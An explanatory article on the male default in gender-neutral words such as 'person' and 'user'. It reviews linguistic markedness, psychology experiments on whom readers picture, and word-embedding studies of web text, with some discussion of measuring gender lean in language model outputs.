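# The male default in "person", "user" and other unmarked terms in language models

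## How a gender-neutral word can stand for men

The male default is the tendency to read or use words that apply to anybody, such as "person", "people" and "user", as if they referred to men, and to depict people of unstated gender as men. Philosophers and linguists described this tendency first. Psychologists then tested it on readers, and computer scientists now look for it in large collections of text and in what AI systems write and draw.

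Suppose someone types "Write about a person who uses this app" into a chatbot. The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned to continue text from a large amount of writing. A story about a person nearly always needs a name and a pronoun. The prompt gives neither, so the model has to fill them in, with Daniel or Maria, and "he", "she" or "they". If the same prompt is entered a hundred times, how many of the hundred people are men?

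### Marked and unmarked terms

Linguists call the plain member of a pair of words the unmarked term and the member with the extra label the marked term. Speakers use the unmarked term when they want to signal nothing special. *Against markedness (and what to replace it with)* (Haspelmath, 2006) traces the distinction to the study of speech sounds. In the 1930s, Nikolai Trubetzkoy saw that in some pairs of sounds, one member has a feature, which he called a mark, that the other lacks. German "d" and "t" form such a pair. Only "t" can occur at the end of a German syllable, so the contrast disappears there, and Trubetzkoy took "d", the sound that can't occur there, to be the marked one.

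The linguist Roman Jakobson applied the idea of markedness to word meanings in 1932. In Russian, "oslitsa" means a female donkey and is marked for female sex. "Osël", donkey, is unmarked for sex, so a speaker can use it for donkeys in general, including females. But if someone asks "Is that an oslitsa?" and hears "No, an osël", the reply plainly means a male. Waugh (1982), in *Marked and unmarked*, called the wide reading of the unmarked word the zero-meaning and the narrow one the minus-meaning, and held that the narrow reading arises when a speaker has a particular individual in mind and contrasts the two terms. On this account, a male default is a shift from the wide reading to the narrow one when nothing in the context calls for it.

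Jakobson had extended markedness from grammar to social groups by 1930. Wurzel's *On Markedness* opens with a letter in which he told Trubetzkoy that the Chekists, the Soviet secret police, assumed everyone belonged to the White Guard, their enemies in the civil war, unless it was proved otherwise in the individual case. Jakobson remarked that Soviet allegiance was the marked element there. The extension to social groups is usually dated later. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) credits Claude Lévi-Strauss with taking markedness beyond grammar in 1963, and Waugh with applying it to gender and race. Waugh observed that masculinity tends to be the unmarked gender, and that American texts typically leave the race of White people unmentioned but often label everyone else's.

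The label can also fall on men. English speakers say "football" and "women's football", but also "nurse" and "male nurse". The linguist Tannen describes the unmarked form as the one whose meaning "goes without saying", and holds that for most English words this meaning includes being male, while endings such as "-ess" and "-ette" signal the female. "Nurse" instead implies a woman, presumably because most nurses are women. "Cow" is also female by default, since farmers keep many cows and few bulls.

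These examples mix several senses of "marked", which is Haspelmath's complaint about the term. He counts twelve senses in linguistics and would rather linguists stopped using the word. It can mean that a word has an extra piece, like "lioness", that it has a narrower meaning even without an extra piece, like "bitch" compared with "dog", or just that it is rare. Haspelmath thinks frequency of use explains much of what linguists attribute to markedness. Speakers use shorter forms for things they mention often, so English has "stallion" and "mare" but only "male hippo" and "female hippo".

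Haspelmath turns to what listeners infer when frequency is not enough of an explanation. In Maidu, a language of California, "majdy" means "human being", and speakers also use it for a member of their own people, while a white person is a "wolem majdy". Haspelmath sees no need to give "majdy" two meanings, because a listener in Maidu society assumes that a speaker who meant an outsider would have said so. A speaker can cancel the assumption by adding that this human being comes from elsewhere. Such inferences sometimes become part of a word's meaning. In several Mayan languages of Chiapas, "čih" meant "deer", and when Europeans brought sheep, speakers called them "cotton deer". As sheep became the more important animal, speakers dropped the "cotton", and in one dialect "čih" can now only mean "sheep".

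"Person" has not hardened in this way, as Haspelmath's tests for pairs of words show. "Man" fails nearly all of them. Nobody says "I saw a man" about a woman, and "man" includes women only in statements about humanity at large, a pattern he finds in no other English word. "Person" passes because a woman is a person, "I saw a person" is true if the person was a woman, and "that's a person, not a woman" makes no sense. The meaning of "person" includes women as fully as the meaning of "vehicle" includes buses. If readers still picture a man, they are inferring that the person is male, much as the Maidu listener inferred that the person was Maidu. "Marked" and "unmarked" are still useful names for the labelled and plain members of a pair, as long as nobody treats them as an explanation.

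### Generic masculines, neutral words and stereotypes

"He", "person" and "engineer" can each be read as meaning a man, but for different reasons. They should therefore be treated separately, though discussions of gender in language often group them together.

The generic masculine is a masculine form that speakers use for people of any or unknown gender, such as "he" for any reader or "mankind" for humanity. Jarrett (2008), in *Can grammar be sexist?*, explains that French and German speakers also use a masculine plural noun for a group of footballers or hairdressers whose gender is mixed, unknown or irrelevant. The same form can also refer specifically to men, and Gygax et al. (2021), in *The masculine form in grammatically gendered languages*, use this ambiguity to explain why readers tend to think of men. Grammar does not require the generic form to be masculine. Speakers of Jarawara,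 a language of the Brazilian Amazon, use the feminine when they do not know someone's sex.

The words "person", "people" and "user" have no male sense. *Transcending the "Male Code"* (Seaborn, Chandra and Fabre, 2023) uses the term "implicit masculine bias" both for using masculine words as if they were neutral and for treating humanity as masculine without using a masculine word. The term also covers older names such as androcentrism and "male by default". An editor can remove a generic "he" by writing "they", but "a person" has no masculine word to replace.

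"Engineer" and "nurse" name no gender either, but a reader who pictures a man for "engineer" and a woman for "nurse" may be following, or exaggerating, who mostly does each job. The same explanation doesn't work for a lean toward men in "person", since about half of all people are women. The prompt about the app has elements of both cases. "A person" is neutral, but "this app" might be a pregnancy tracker or a fantasy football tool, so the choice of Maria or Daniel may owe more to the app's likely customers than to the word "person".

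### The people = male hypothesis

The idea that the male default goes deeper than grammar is older than the experiments. De Beauvoir (1949), in *The Second Sex*, wrote that "man represents both the positive and the neutral", while woman represents only the negative. As with Jakobson's donkey, one term covers both the male and the whole species. Her evidence was the generic masculine, the common use of "man" for human beings in general, but she made a broader claim. Just as the ancients defined the oblique against an absolute vertical, she wrote, there is "an absolute human type, the masculine". In her account, a man therefore never needs to introduce himself as a member of his sex, whereas a woman must first say that she is a woman to define herself. If de Beauvoir was right, replacing "man" with "person" does not change the assumption that the standard human is male.

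Researchers can test that, and the people = male hypothesis puts it in a form they can work with: the concept of a person is closer to the concept of a man than to that of a woman. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, write it as an inequality,

Sim(people, men) > Sim(people, women),

where Sim stands for similarity. They found that it held in more than 630 billion words of web text, even after they removed words such as "he" that double as generic masculines.

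Even a small difference in similarity satisfies the inequality, which does not require every unspecified person to be a man. It also does not distinguish between the two directions of bias that Silveira described in 1980. People may think of a man when they hear "a person", and they may be readier to call someone "a person" when they see a man than when they see a woman. An experiment that tests one direction does not show whether the other exists.

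### What "default" can mean

When researchers report a male default they may be talking about text, about readers or about models, and they need different evidence for each.

A male default in text means that writers use "person" in contexts more like those of "man" than those of "woman". This can be true even if no reader pictures anyone in particular. In readers, it means that someone who reads "a user" imagines a man, which experimenters test by asking for a name or description, for example. In a language model, it means that responses to prompts that don't specify a gender include men more often than women.

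A collection of text can lean male because it includes decades of reports about generals and senators, even if its present readers picture women as readily as men. Language models learn from text, so they probably pick up some of this lean. But developers then train chatbots on examples of answers they prefer, which can weaken the lean or even reverse it.

### Embeddings, prompts and samples

For text, the usual instrument is the word embedding, a list of numbers that represents a word by the contexts in which it occurs. Bailey and colleagues used lists of 300 numbers. The reasoning behind them is that a word's neighbours give away its meaning. Someone who reads that Joe boiled water in the balak for tea will guess that a balak is a sort of kettle, because "boiled", "water" and "tea" turn up around "kettle" as well. A program that works through billions of words gives such a pair similar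 lists for the same reason. To compare two lists, a and b, researchers compute their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Researchers calculate the cosine between two words by multiplying their lists of numbers entry by entry, adding up the products, treating each list as an arrow, and dividing by the product of the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. "Scientist" scores 0.767 with "researcher", 0.204 with "smart" and 0.036 with "instead". To test the people = male hypothesis, Bailey and colleagues took each word for people, averaged its cosines with the words for men and, separately, with the words for women, and compared the two averages. The difference shows whether the word is used more like the words for men or the words for women, and by how much. It doesn't measure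 what share of the people in a text are men.

Given the prompt about the app, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary (a word or a piece of one) a probability of coming next. The program draws one token, a step called sampling, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. At some point it produces a word that sets the gender, such as "Daniel" or "she", and the rest of the answer usually matches. The same prompt can therefore lead to a vast number of answers, each with its own probability, and the user sees one of them. The chance of a man is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers with a man in them. Since no one can list them all, researchers run the prompt many times and count how many answers include a man. Cheng and colleagues, who had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 describe imaginary people, collected 15 answers to each of six prompts for every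 group they studied.

For a single word, researchers can look at a model's probabilities directly. In *Crossing the Gender Binary*, Liu, Dubossarsky and Ahnert (2026) hid words in sentences from novels and had RoBERTa, a model that fills gaps in text, return its five most likely candidates for each gap. When the hidden word was "person" or "people" in general fiction, most predictions were neutral (52.4%), but masculine predictions (14.9%) were about twice as common as feminine ones (7.5%).

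A default has a strength as well as a direction. If one model answers the app prompt with a man 60% of the time and a woman 40% of the time, and another answers with a man every time, both have a male default. Someone who uses the second model will never see a woman in its answers, while someone who uses the first may not notice the default at all. The strength also matters when researchers use "person" as the neutral baseline for other prompts, because they are then comparing against a mixture of men and women whose proportions depend on the model.

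A single answer that contains a man cannot distinguish these models, and a handful of answers may not either, because the 60% model produces five men in a row about 8% of the time (0.6 to the fifth power). Telling 60% from an even split is harder still. With 15 answers, the usual 95% margin of error is about 25 percentage points either way, and reducing it to ten points takes roughly a hundred answers.

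The settings can also make a weak default look strong. One setting, the temperature, controls how the program draws words. At temperature 1, which Cheng and colleagues chose for variety, it draws words in proportion to their probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the most likely words, and at 0 the program always takes the most likely one. Suppose the model gives "he" a probability of 60% and "she" 40%. At temperature 0.5 the program squares both probabilities and rescales them, so "he" appears in 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%, of answers. At temperature 0 "he" appears in every answer, so a researcher who only counts answers will report a default of 100%, even though the model gives "he" a probability of 60%.

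The count also depends on how researchers treat answers without a gender. Sixty men and forty women is a different result from sixty men, ten women and thirty people called "they", even though the share of men is the same. Whether 60% is a male lean also depends on the baseline. For "person", the obvious baseline is half. For "engineer", it could be the share of men in the profession. If that share is 80%, a model that makes 60% of its engineers men is describing a higher proportion of women than the profession has.

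## Whom people picture when they read "person" or "user"

A reader who imagines the user of the app may have to supply a missing gender, just as the chatbot does, and psychologists have studied how readers do this since the 1970s. They describe somebody without giving a gender, ask participants to continue the story, name the character or draw a picture, and then count the men and women. Often at least two thirds of the characters are men. It is harder to tell how much of this comes from the word "person" or "user", because participants' own gender can also affect whom they imagine, as can the name, job or product that most experiments mention.

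### Stories about nobody in particular

Gardner and Brown-Schmidt (2024), in *Biased inferences about gender from names*, trace the finding that readers take an unspecified person for a man to work by Moulton and colleagues (1978), Silveira (1980), Gastil (1990) and Hamilton (1991). In a 1988 experiment by Hamilton, participants wrote about a generic figure, such as a pedestrian about to cross a street, and then described whom they had imagined. They had imagined men twice as often as women, and they chose men's names two and a half times as often as women's. Gastil had fewer than a hundred American undergraduates read sentences aloud and describe the image that came to mind. When the sentence contained "they", the male students mostly described men.

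Hamilton's 1991 experiments also tested the other direction of bias that Silveira had described, in which people see a man and say "person". American participants tended to call a male character a person and a female character a woman. *Investigation of gender bias in the mental imagery of faces* (Kunst, Juettemeier and colleagues, 2023) cites a similar result for Russian from Pashkova (2018), whose participants used neutral terms about 20% of the time for male characters and less than 1% for female characters.

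Merritt and Kok (1995) gave participants a story about a character with a gender-neutral name and no gendered pronouns. About 75% labelled the character as male, and Merritt and Harrison (2006) found much the same. The story had no generic "he" to explain this, but the name might explain some of it. Androgynous American names that lean masculine are much more common than those that lean feminine, so a reader who says "male" may just be making a good guess from the name.

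### Names, pronouns and memory

So Gardner and Brown-Schmidt began by asking 50 people to rate 90 first names from 1 (definitely masculine) to 7 (definitely feminine), then chose 21 that covered the range. The average rating was 4.19, slightly on the feminine side of the midpoint.

In the first experiment, 457 Americans completed short texts. In one text, a character called "Jordan", "Smith" or "Jordan Smith" gets up early to walk the dog, and the text breaks off at "After making coffee". Participants who saw only surnames continued with "he" 82% of the time and with "she" 8% of the time. In the rest, they avoided a gendered pronoun, usually by repeating the name.

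Some of those participants may have meant "he" generically. In the second experiment, 1,351 people read seven two-sentence stories, did some arithmetic, and then typed the gender of the character who had made coffee or walked the dog. They could answer that they didn't know. For characters with only a surname, 80% of answers were "male" and 13% "female". So generic "he" can't be the main explanation, although the male lean was somewhat weaker than in the pronouns.

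First names greatly reduced the lean toward men but didn't remove it. A name had to be somewhat feminine, not just neutral, before participants preferred "she" or remembered a woman. The evidence for this remaining lean is weaker, because in the first experiment the overall lean in the first-name and full-name conditions was no longer statistically significant once the researchers excluded answers without a gendered pronoun. In the memory experiment, it remained significant after the same exclusion. The lean was smaller still in two further experiments, which used paragraph-long news stories that mentioned the character four times, always with the full name first. Readers who saw only the surname after the first mention remembered a man 1,529 times and a woman 1,292 times.

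The 80% figure probably overstates the effect of "person" alone, because English speakers use surnames to refer to men more often than to women, so "Smith" also suggests a man. Still, it is close to Merritt and Kok's 75%, and Gardner and Brown-Schmidt point out that the bias is about as large as it was 20 to 30 years earlier.

Two experiments that Gardner and Brown-Schmidt review suggest that readers' bias toward men doesn't simply reflect a belief that men are more common. In Boyce and colleagues (2019), one group estimated that 49% of bakers were women, while another group continued a story about a baker and used "she" only about 30% of the time. Von der Malsburg and colleagues (2020) ran a similar comparison during the 2016 US presidential campaign. Participants gave Hillary Clinton a 50–60% chance of winning, but those who completed a sentence about the next president wrote "she" only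 around 10% of the time and "they" about half the time.

### Singular "they"

Readers may still assume a gender when a writer uses "they" to leave it open. According to *The face of "hen"*, a report on a Swedish research project, people associated neutral words such as "person" with men more often than they did "hen", a gender-neutral pronoun that came into wide use in Sweden in the 2010s.

In the project's English-language experiment, 411 Americans read a recruiter's summary of an applicant for a real-estate agent job, then picked the applicant's photograph from four, two of men and two of women. When the summary used "they", 68.4% picked a man, and when it used "the applicant", 62.1% did. The shares for "he/she" (44.0%) and the invented pronoun "ze" (49.5%) did not differ significantly from half. In a Swedish version with 417 participants, 67.9% picked a man for "the applicant", 50% for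 the Swedish "he/she" and 56.2% for "hen".

The photographs forced a choice, so a reader with no gender in mind had to guess. Such guesses pull the result towards 50%, which makes 68.4% for "they" more striking, but they also make it hard to show that a word is neutral. Around a hundred people read each version, and 56.2% of 105 readers is compatible with a true share anywhere from 47% to 66%. The evidence for "ze" is also weaker than it looks, since 62.5% of the readers who had never seen the word before picked a man. "He/she" has the best claim to balance, presumably because it mentions a woman. But the Swedish team found that it led readers to imagine people with more typically masculine or feminine looks than "hen" did.

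*Is "They" a Truly Gender-Neutral Pronoun?*, a student project, also reports preliminary results suggesting that people tend to picture a man when they read "they" or "the applicant", and that the topic may affect whom they picture.

### Drawing a "user"

The experiments described so far concern pedestrians, bakers and people with surnames, but Bradley, MacArthur and colleagues (2015), in *Gendered or Neutral?*, tested words such as "user" and "person" on their own. They counted words for people in papers from CHI 2014, a large conference on human-computer interaction, and found 17,663 instances of "user", 14,523 of "participant" and 2,337 of "person", followed by "designer" and "researcher". They then recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker thought about "a user", or one of the other words, for ten seconds, drew one sitting down, and only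 then answered questions about the figure's gender, age and ethnicity. The researchers analysed 757 responses from 433 workers, some of whom drew several words.

Bradley and colleagues tested whether the drawings of men and women departed from an even split. Their statistic is

χ² = N(2p − 1)²

where N is the number of drawings and p the share that show a man. For drawings of "a user" by men, χ² is 39.6 and N is 71, which gives a p of 0.87, or 62 drawings out of 71. The same calculation recovers the other splits. Where the result was not significant, the statistic gives the size of the lean but not its direction, so the table shows both possibilities.

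| Word | Men who drew a man | Women who drew a man |
|---|---|---|
| user | 87% (62 of 71) | 65% (32 of 49) |
| person | 80% (69 of 86) | 42% or 58% (of 50) |
| participant | 85% (64 of 75) | 47% or 53% (of 47) |
| designer | 75% (46 of 61) | 40% or 60% (of 53) |
| researcher | 91% (58 of 64) | 77% (40 of 52) |

Men drew mostly men for every word. Women also drew mostly men for "user" and "researcher", but their drawings for "person", "participant" and "designer" did not differ significantly from an even split. Bradley and colleagues therefore suggest writing "person" instead of "user" where possible, though they call this a partial solution because men still drew mostly men for "person".

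The case for swapping one word for the other is weaker than it seems, because a significant result for one and a non-significant result for the other doesn't show that the two differ. With only 50 drawings by women, the margin of error for "person" is about plus or minus 14 percentage points. Among women, "person" and "user" are hardly distinguishable if 58% of those drawings were of men, but they probably do differ if the figure was 42%. Among men, the seven-point difference between the two words could easily be due to chance.

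"User" also has associations of its own. Many participants drew someone typing at a computer, and only six included a phone or tablet. Nine drew a drug user, with needles or smoking equipment. A drawing of a man at a desktop computer may reflect old ideas about who uses computers as much as a male default for people in general. "Person" is therefore the better test of the people = male hypothesis, and the men in this experiment drew a man for it four times out of five.

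### Imagining the user of a product

Designers usually think of a user as somebody who uses a particular thing, and they often write a short fictional description of that user, called a persona. In *Characterizing the Default Persona During Design*, Sim, Radka and colleagues (2025) investigated who appears in these personas when nobody has specified a gender.

The researchers first asked 130 Americans which of 20 technologies they would like to own if money were no issue. From the answers, they chose four. A health-tracking watch and a home security system appealed to women and men about equally, a social media platform appealed more to women, and augmented-reality glasses appealed more to men. New participants then had to "imagine a person living in the U.S. who is a user of" one of the four. They gave the person a first name and answered eight questions about that person's day, education,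 character and so on. The researchers noted the pronouns participants used in their answers and asked about gender only at the end. They excluded anyone who admitted using ChatGPT or another AI system for the answers.

Of 213 lay participants, 69% described a man and 29.6% a woman. The researchers repeated the experiment with 34 students in a professional master's programme, most of whom had worked as software developers, and 76.5% described a man. Of 182 people recruited online who had experience as developers, software engineers or product managers, 75.8% described a man. Two lay participants described someone outside the categories of man and woman, and none of the experts did.

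The results varied widely by product. For each product, the table compares the share of women among the people who wanted it with the share among its imagined users.

| Product | Women among those who wanted it | Women imagined by lay participants | Women imagined by online experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health watch | 49.0% | 34.6% | 24.4% |
| Home security system | 49.5% | 17.9% | 12.5% |
| Social media platform | 56.2% | 56.0% | 42.6% |
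| Augmented-reality glasses | 27.4% | 12.7% | 16.7% |

Social media is the exception. Lay participants imagined women about as often as women had expressed interest in it. The experts imagined women less often, but their figure did not differ significantly from that level or from the share of women in the population. Similarly, five of the nine social media users imagined by the master's students were women, though groups that small are weak evidence.

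Despite this apparent balance, women described a woman more often than men did. Among lay participants who imagined a social media user, 80% of women and 23.5% of men described a woman. Across all four products, lay women described a woman 44.2% of the time and lay men 13.5%. For online experts, the figures were 50.0% for women and 17.5% for men.

Participants filled in other traits besides gender. About three quarters of the users that lay participants and online experts imagined were white, and most had a college education. Online experts described 21 of the 138 men they imagined as tech-savvy or similar, but only one of the 44 women.

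### Do people just picture themselves?

The gap between men and women participants suggests that people partly imagine someone like themselves. If most participants are men, this could produce a majority of imagined men without a male default. In Sim and colleagues' online expert sample, 144 of the 182 participants were men.

Giving men's and women's responses equal weight roughly corrects for the gender mix of a sample. If men and women are equally inclined to picture their own gender, the two tendencies cancel, leaving the default they share. This correction raises the share of imagined women from 24% to 34% among Sim and colleagues' online experts. Among the lay participants, more than half of whom were women, it lowers the share slightly, from 30% to 29%. The lean towards men therefore remains in both samples, but the experts' apparently stronger bias disappears, because it came from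 the number of men in their sample.

With the same correction applied to the drawings, an evenly mixed group would draw a man about 76% of the time for "user". For "person", the figure would be 61% or 69%, depending on which way the women's drawings leaned. So "person" leans male in a mixed group even at 61%, the figure less favourable to the people = male hypothesis.

This also casts doubt on the idea that women read "person" as neutral. Women who share the male default but also tend to picture someone like themselves could end up picturing a man about half the time. In men, both tendencies would favor picturing a man. Bailey and LaFrance found a similar pattern in 2016 when they asked people to come up with a typical person. Kunst and colleagues report that almost all the men in that study listed a man, as did half of the women.

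Own-gender projection can't explain why women mostly picture men in some studies. In the drawing experiment, 65% of women drew a man for "user". Among Sim and colleagues' lay participants, nearly four fifths of the women imagined someone other than a woman using the security system, a product that women wanted about as much as men did. When Gardner and Brown-Schmidt's participants had only a surname, men and women did not differ in how often they remembered the character as female.

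Burkins, Kurdi and Bailey's *Men as people, women as gendered* tested for the male default without asking participants to invent a character. Its three preregistered studies, with 1,627 participants, used the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly and accurately people sort words when two categories share a response. Both men and women did better when male names were paired with "person" and female names with gender words such as "woman" than when the pairings were reversed. The test scores both pairings together, so it can't separate a strong link between men and "person" from a strong link between women and gender.

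Men in these studies also associated "person" with themselves more than with others. Women's results were mixed, and in two of the three studies they associated "person" more with others. If men project themselves onto "a person" more strongly than women do, averaging the two groups does not remove all of the projection. But if men apply the word to themselves more easily than women do, it is hardly neutral.

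### The product, the country and the question

Men's greater interest in the products explains a few percentage points of the male majority in Sim and colleagues' experiment, but not most of it. Women made up 27.4% of the people who wanted augmented-reality glasses, so a participant who imagined a man using them was making a reasonable guess. But averaged over the four products, women were about 45% of those interested, while only 30% of the users imagined by lay participants and 24% of those imagined by online experts were women.

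The comparison is less precise than the published tests suggest, because Sim and colleagues treated the interest figures as exact even though each came from no more than 100 people. With that uncertainty included, the lay result for the health watch is doubtful, but the gap for the security system is still large. The figures also measure interest in a product rather than use of it, and participants may have believed, rightly or wrongly, that men install most security systems.

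Every condition paired "a person living in the U.S." with a product, and the prompt contains both "person" and "user". The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of either word from that of the technology. It does show that the default changes with context, since the users that lay participants imagined for a social media platform were close to gender balance.

Most of this research uses American samples, but the male lean is not only American. South Asian participants were the largest ethnic group in Bradley and colleagues' data, with 313 responses compared with 223 from Caucasian participants. The Swedish experiment with "the applicant" also produced results much like those of its American counterpart.

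The form of the question makes more difference, and in one case it reversed the result. Kunst and colleagues expected to find the male default in people's mental images of faces, and tested students in China, Ghana, Norway, Pakistan, Turkey and the United States. They started from an average of male and female faces and covered it with random visual noise, which made each version look slightly different. Each of the 645 participants saw 300 pairs of these versions and picked the one in each pair that looked more like "a typical person". Combining the noise from a participant's choices produces a rough picture of the face they had in mind.

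A face-classification program labelled about 94% of these pictures as women, but that share exaggerates the effect. When the researchers compared the pictures with the starting face, the average probability of a match was 0.23 for the female face and 0.18 for the male one. Human raters in every country also saw the pictures as somewhat more female than the starting images. In a second study, 115 Americans produced separate faces for a person, a woman and a man. The person's face resembled the woman's more than the man's, but this was clear only among women participants. Among men, the two resemblances were almost equal once the researchers had removed the shared starting face.

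This finding is the most direct challenge to the male default in readers. Both studies were preregistered, and the researchers had predicted the opposite. But the pictures contained little information by a standard measure of how far a picture departs from random clicking, and many participants may have had no particular face in mind. The starting face was white and made from Scandinavian photographs, which limits what the study can establish about faces in Ghana or China.

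Kunst and colleagues suggest that people may think of a typical person as a man and yet have a more female-looking default face, because features such as large eyes are common to women and children, whereas only some adult men have beards. If that is right, the results don't conflict, because people rely on the default face when they choose a face and on their idea of a typical person when they choose a name. A prompt for a story about a user is much closer to the tasks with names and pronouns, where the lean towards men is well supported.

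## How "people" and "person" are used in web text and books

People who picture a man when they read "a person" may have learned to do so partly from what they read. Bailey and colleagues looked for a male lean in a May 2017 snapshot of the web by Common Crawl, an organisation that archives web pages. The snapshot contains more than 630 billion words, mostly English, from 2.96 billion pages, ranging from patents and news to travel blogs. The researchers used embeddings that a program called fastText had already produced from this text, partly because developers were using them in their own software, where any lean could have practical effects.

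### Thirty words for people

Bailey and colleagues chose words to represent the concepts of people, women and men. They based the gendered lists on a text-analysis dictionary, dropping narrow terms such as "aunt" and adding synonyms. Six coders who did not know the hypothesis rated how well each word fitted its concept and suggested others. The final lists contain 30 words for people, 38 for women and 36 for men. The words for people include "person", "someone", "they" and "humanity", but also "tribe", "souls" and "yall". "User" is not among them, so the study can't show whether it leans male too.

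The researchers compared the words by cosine similarity. Suppose embeddings had three numbers instead of 300, and "person" was (2, 1, 2), "man" was (1, 2, 2) and "woman" was (2, −2, 1). Each of these lists has a length of 3, since the squares of its numbers add up to 9. The similarities are then

cos(person, man) = (2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2) / (3×3) = 8/9 ≈ 0.89

cos(person, woman) = (2×2 + 1×(−2) + 2×1) / (3×3) = 4/9 ≈ 0.44

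In this invented case, writers use "person" much more like "man" than like "woman". The gap in real text is far smaller. Across all 2,220 pairings of a word for people with a gendered word, the average cosine similarity was 0.16 with words for men and 0.14 with words for women.

Researchers judge the size of the 0.02 difference by dividing it by the typical spread of the scores, which gives an effect size called d. Here d is 0.465, a medium effect by the usual conventions. If the scores follow a bell curve and two words for people are picked at random, the first word's score with men will be higher than the second word's score with women about 63% of the time. With no lean toward either gender, the figure would be 50%.

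### Traits, verbs and a lopsided stereotype

If the standard person is a man, words that describe people should also occur in contexts more like those of words for men than those of words for women. Bailey and colleagues tested this with two lists of personality traits and one of verbs. They repeated every test with GloVe, a different program for making embeddings.

| Words compared with the gendered words | Number | d (fastText) | d (GloVe) |
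|---|---|---|---|
| Words for people | 30 | 0.465 | 0.67 |
| Traits from personality research | 538 | 0.286 | 0.26 |
| Traits from research on stereotypes | 178 | 0.194 | 0.28 |
| Verbs for what people do or undergo | 252 | 0.264 | 0.40 |

All eight results lean towards men, though the leans for traits and verbs are mostly small.

The researchers then split the traits by stereotype. Three raters agreed that 145 traits in the first list were typical of one gender, such as "brave" for men and "compassionate" for women. Words for women were closer to the female-typed traits than to the male-typed ones (d = 0.344), while words for men were about equally close to both (d = 0.056). The second list gave similar results (d = 0.295 for women's words and 0.036 for men's). Earlier researchers had sorted the verbs by whether Wikipedia used them more with women, like "giggle", or with men, like "kill".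 Words for women were closer to the female-typed verbs (d = 0.544). Words for men were, if anything, also closer to the female-typed verbs, but the difference was not significant (d = 0.202).

Bailey's broad conclusion from this, in Scientific American's *A 630-Billion-Word Internet Analysis Shows 'People' Is Interpreted as 'Men'*, was that people "tend to think of men just in generic terms". Earlier embedding research had found seemingly symmetrical stereotypes, with women tied to one set of traits and men to another. Charlesworth and Banaji (2021), for example, reported gender stereotypes across books, films, television and conversations.

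Bailey and colleagues argue that the standard test can't reveal a lopsided stereotype. The test subtracts each verb's similarity to women's words from its similarity to men's words, averages the results for male-typed and female-typed verbs separately, and subtracts one average from the other. With the averages from the *Supplementary online materials* to their paper, the verbs give

(0.11 − 0.09) − (0.11 − 0.11) = 0.02

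But quite different patterns lead to the same answer, as the two invented rows in this table show.

| Pattern | Men's words, male-typed verbs | Men's words, female-typed verbs | Women's words, male-typed verbs | Women's words, female-typed verbs | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Both genders stereotyped | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
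| Only men stereotyped | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The same problem affects comparisons of effect size. Bailey and colleagues compare their d of 0.465 with a d of 1.24 for the association of men with science and women with the arts. The larger figure comes from a difference between two differences, so the two figures are not on the same scale.

The four separate averages are more informative than the single test result, but they don't establish that text treats men as generic and only women as a type. Female-typed verbs such as "kiss" and "laugh" may simply occur near gendered words of both kinds more often than male-typed verbs such as "appoint" and "exempt", which suit institutions. If this adds 0.01 to the female-typed verbs' similarity to both men's and women's words, subtracting it leaves a symmetrical stereotype, with men's words at 0.11 for male-typed verbs and 0.10 for female-typed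 ones, and women's words at 0.09 and 0.10. One of the GloVe results supports this explanation, because men's words were significantly closer to the female-typed verbs (0.17) than to the male-typed ones (0.15), which no stereotype of men predicts. The fastText results for women's words and traits were also only just significant, with p-values of 0.039 and 0.049. The evidence for an overall lean towards men is therefore stronger than the evidence that only women are treated as a type.

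### What the checks rule out

The GloVe results rule out a quirk of fastText as the explanation. Bailey and colleagues also registered their predictions and methods before running the GloVe analysis, which made it harder to pick a convenient analysis afterwards. But GloVe was also trained on Common Crawl, so the analysis did not test the finding on new text, and it used the same word lists.

A second check used different text, a collection of biomedical research and clinical notes. The researchers found virtually the same amount of bias there, so the bias does not come only from the kind of writing that dominates the web. They also argue that if men's writing were the main source, the bias should have been larger in this collection, because men are overrepresented among biomedical authors. This argument is weaker, because clinical notes differ from blogs in many ways besides who wrote them.

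Generic masculines were one possible explanation for the effect. If "he" often means anybody, it will appear in contexts similar to those of "person" for grammatical reasons. Bailey and colleagues removed "he", "him", "his", "himself", "man" and similar forms from their word list, along with their female counterparts. The effect hardly changed with fastText (d = 0.43) and grew with GloVe (d = 0.76), so generic "he" can't explain it. Other generic masculines could still contribute, because the list kept "guys", which speakers use for mixed groups, and "men", which older writing uses for humanity.

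The researchers also left out one word at a time and got similar results, so the finding doesn't depend on any single word. It could still depend on several words that are used in similar ways, such as "men" and "guys" together. Finally, they randomly split the gendered words into two groups 10,000 times, and very rarely found a gap as large as the real one (p < 0.001).

### Frequent words and abstract words

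Word frequency is harder to rule out, although Bailey and colleagues concluded that it could not explain their result. They compared how the words for men and women ranked by frequency in the Common Crawl text and found no significant difference (p = 0.416).

Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) show why this check matters in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*. They shuffled all the words of English Wikipedia into random order, which destroys every context but keeps each word's frequency the same. A sound measure should find no gender bias in the shuffled text, but frequent words still looked male in embeddings from GloVe and Skip-gram. Valentini and colleagues attribute this to the difference in frequency between the male and female words they used for comparison. In Wikipedia, "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times.

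How often "he" occurs in a text can have a large effect on the gender that word embeddings associate with other words. When *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) made "he" rare enough, "war" and "battle" came out as more female than "hostess".

"Person" and "people" are frequent words, so this problem could affect them. Bailey and colleagues' male and female words had similar frequency ranks, and their result held without the pronouns, where the imbalance is likely to be greatest. Both facts support their result. But with only 74 gendered words, their test could easily miss a moderate difference in frequency. Their 10,000 random groupings don't help, because they shuffled the labels on the words, not the text. A direct test would be to shuffle the Common Crawl text, train new embeddings on it and check whether "people" still looks male.

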